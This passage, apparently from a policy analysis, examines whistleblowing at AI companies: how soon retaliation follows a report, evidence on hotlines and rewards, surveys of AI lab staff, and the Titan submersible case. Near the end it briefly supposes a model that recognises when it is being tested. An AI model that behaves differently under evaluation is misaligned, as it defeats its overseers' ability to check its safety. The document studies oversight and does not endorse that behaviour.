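Retaliation tends to come soon after a report. In a later ethics survey, 72% of the employees who had experienced retaliation said it happened within three weeks of their first report, according to National Law Review's *Ethics Survey Underscores Challenges that Corporate Whistleblowers Face*. SB 53's first monthly update on an investigation would arrive after those three weeks.

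### Whether internal reports help companies

The best-known evidence in favour of internal channels comes from Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's study of hotline records. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a 2020 George Washington University study, apparently this one, of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits.

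Executives could reasonably conclude from this that a busy hotline is a good sign. It doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits, since well-run companies may both encourage complaints and get sued less. AIWI also cites a survey by EQS, which sells reporting systems, of more than 1,200 companies. Among those that had lost money through misconduct, a third had uncovered more than 80% of the loss through their reporting channels.

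In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light, more than auditors or the SEC did. In health care, where employees could often sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, the figure was 41%, compared with 14% in industries where they couldn't. This is good evidence that rewards encourage employees to expose fraud, though health care may differ in other ways, and the sample can't include frauds that nobody exposed.

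### What laboratory staff think of their channels

There is no sound public survey of whether staff at AI laboratories know and trust their reporting channels. AIWI says it found, through interviews and an anonymous survey, that many insiders didn't know about their company's system or didn't understand it. One respondent expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another, quoted by Wilson and colleagues, thought an anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for an urgent concern. A third believed that going to the government would have breached a confidentiality agreement. These responses illustrate what some staff fear, but neither publication gives the number of respondents or explains how AIWI recruited them.

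Wilson and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that fuller results would follow within months, but none appear to be public. AIWI has also invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take a survey and promised a report. AIWI relies partly on how it recruits respondents to verify where they work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) contains companies' answers to questions such as who can receive a whistleblower's report. The answers cover what the companies say they offer but not what their staff know about it.

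Outsiders will find it hard to do better. AIWI told Transformer that one AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*). Low response rates also make survey results very uncertain. If a company has 300 safety staff, 60 answer a survey, and 40 of them distrust the hotline, the share of all 300 who distrust it could be anywhere from 13% to 93%, depending on the 240 who didn't answer. A company could get much more accurate results by having an outside firm survey its whole safety staff and publish the response rate.

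AIWI has also published six named and 16 anonymous accounts from insiders at AI and large technology companies. Like the lists behind the 30 cases, these accounts can show what sometimes happens but not how often.

### From fraud to a disputed forecast

The evaluator in version B is fairly similar to the people in these records, because she alleges that an officer skipped a required assessment. In version A she predicts that a model will misbehave, so much of the evidence applies poorly to her.

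Fraud investigators usually have time to act. In Beri and Baker's sample, 80% of the wrongdoing was ongoing, and cases with a known end date had typically lasted about three years. A slow investigation could still stop a fraud like that or recover some of the money, but a model can return to service in days.

False reports about a model are also harder to identify than false reports of fraud. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm if the office receiving them can reject them. An investigator can check a claim of fraud against the accounts, but would need access to the model and new tests to check a claim that it recognises when it is being tested.

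Rewards would help even less. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which wouldn't exceed the SEC's threshold for an award. Even if California paid whistleblowers 30% of that penalty, the evaluator would receive $300,000, or about six and a half months of the median pay reported for Anthropic's engineers. In version A, there might be no penalty at all.

The evidence on retaliation and distrust probably carries over better. A manager whose launch is at stake may resent an objection whether or not it alleges a crime. At least 40% of the people in the 30 cases doubted that anyone would act on their report, much like the nuclear regulators who thought filing a dissent was pointless.

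One of the 30, David Lochridge, did make a forecast. He was director of marine operations at the submersible company OceanGate, and in January 2018 he warned that the carbon-fibre hull of its vessel Titan needed more testing. OceanGate dismissed him. He complained to OSHA, the company sued him, and he dropped the complaint later that year as part of a settlement. Titan reached the wreck of the Titanic in 2021 and again in 2022, which must have made his warning look mistaken. It imploded in June 2023, killing all five people aboard. He probably wouldn't be listed as a notable whistleblower if the hull had held.
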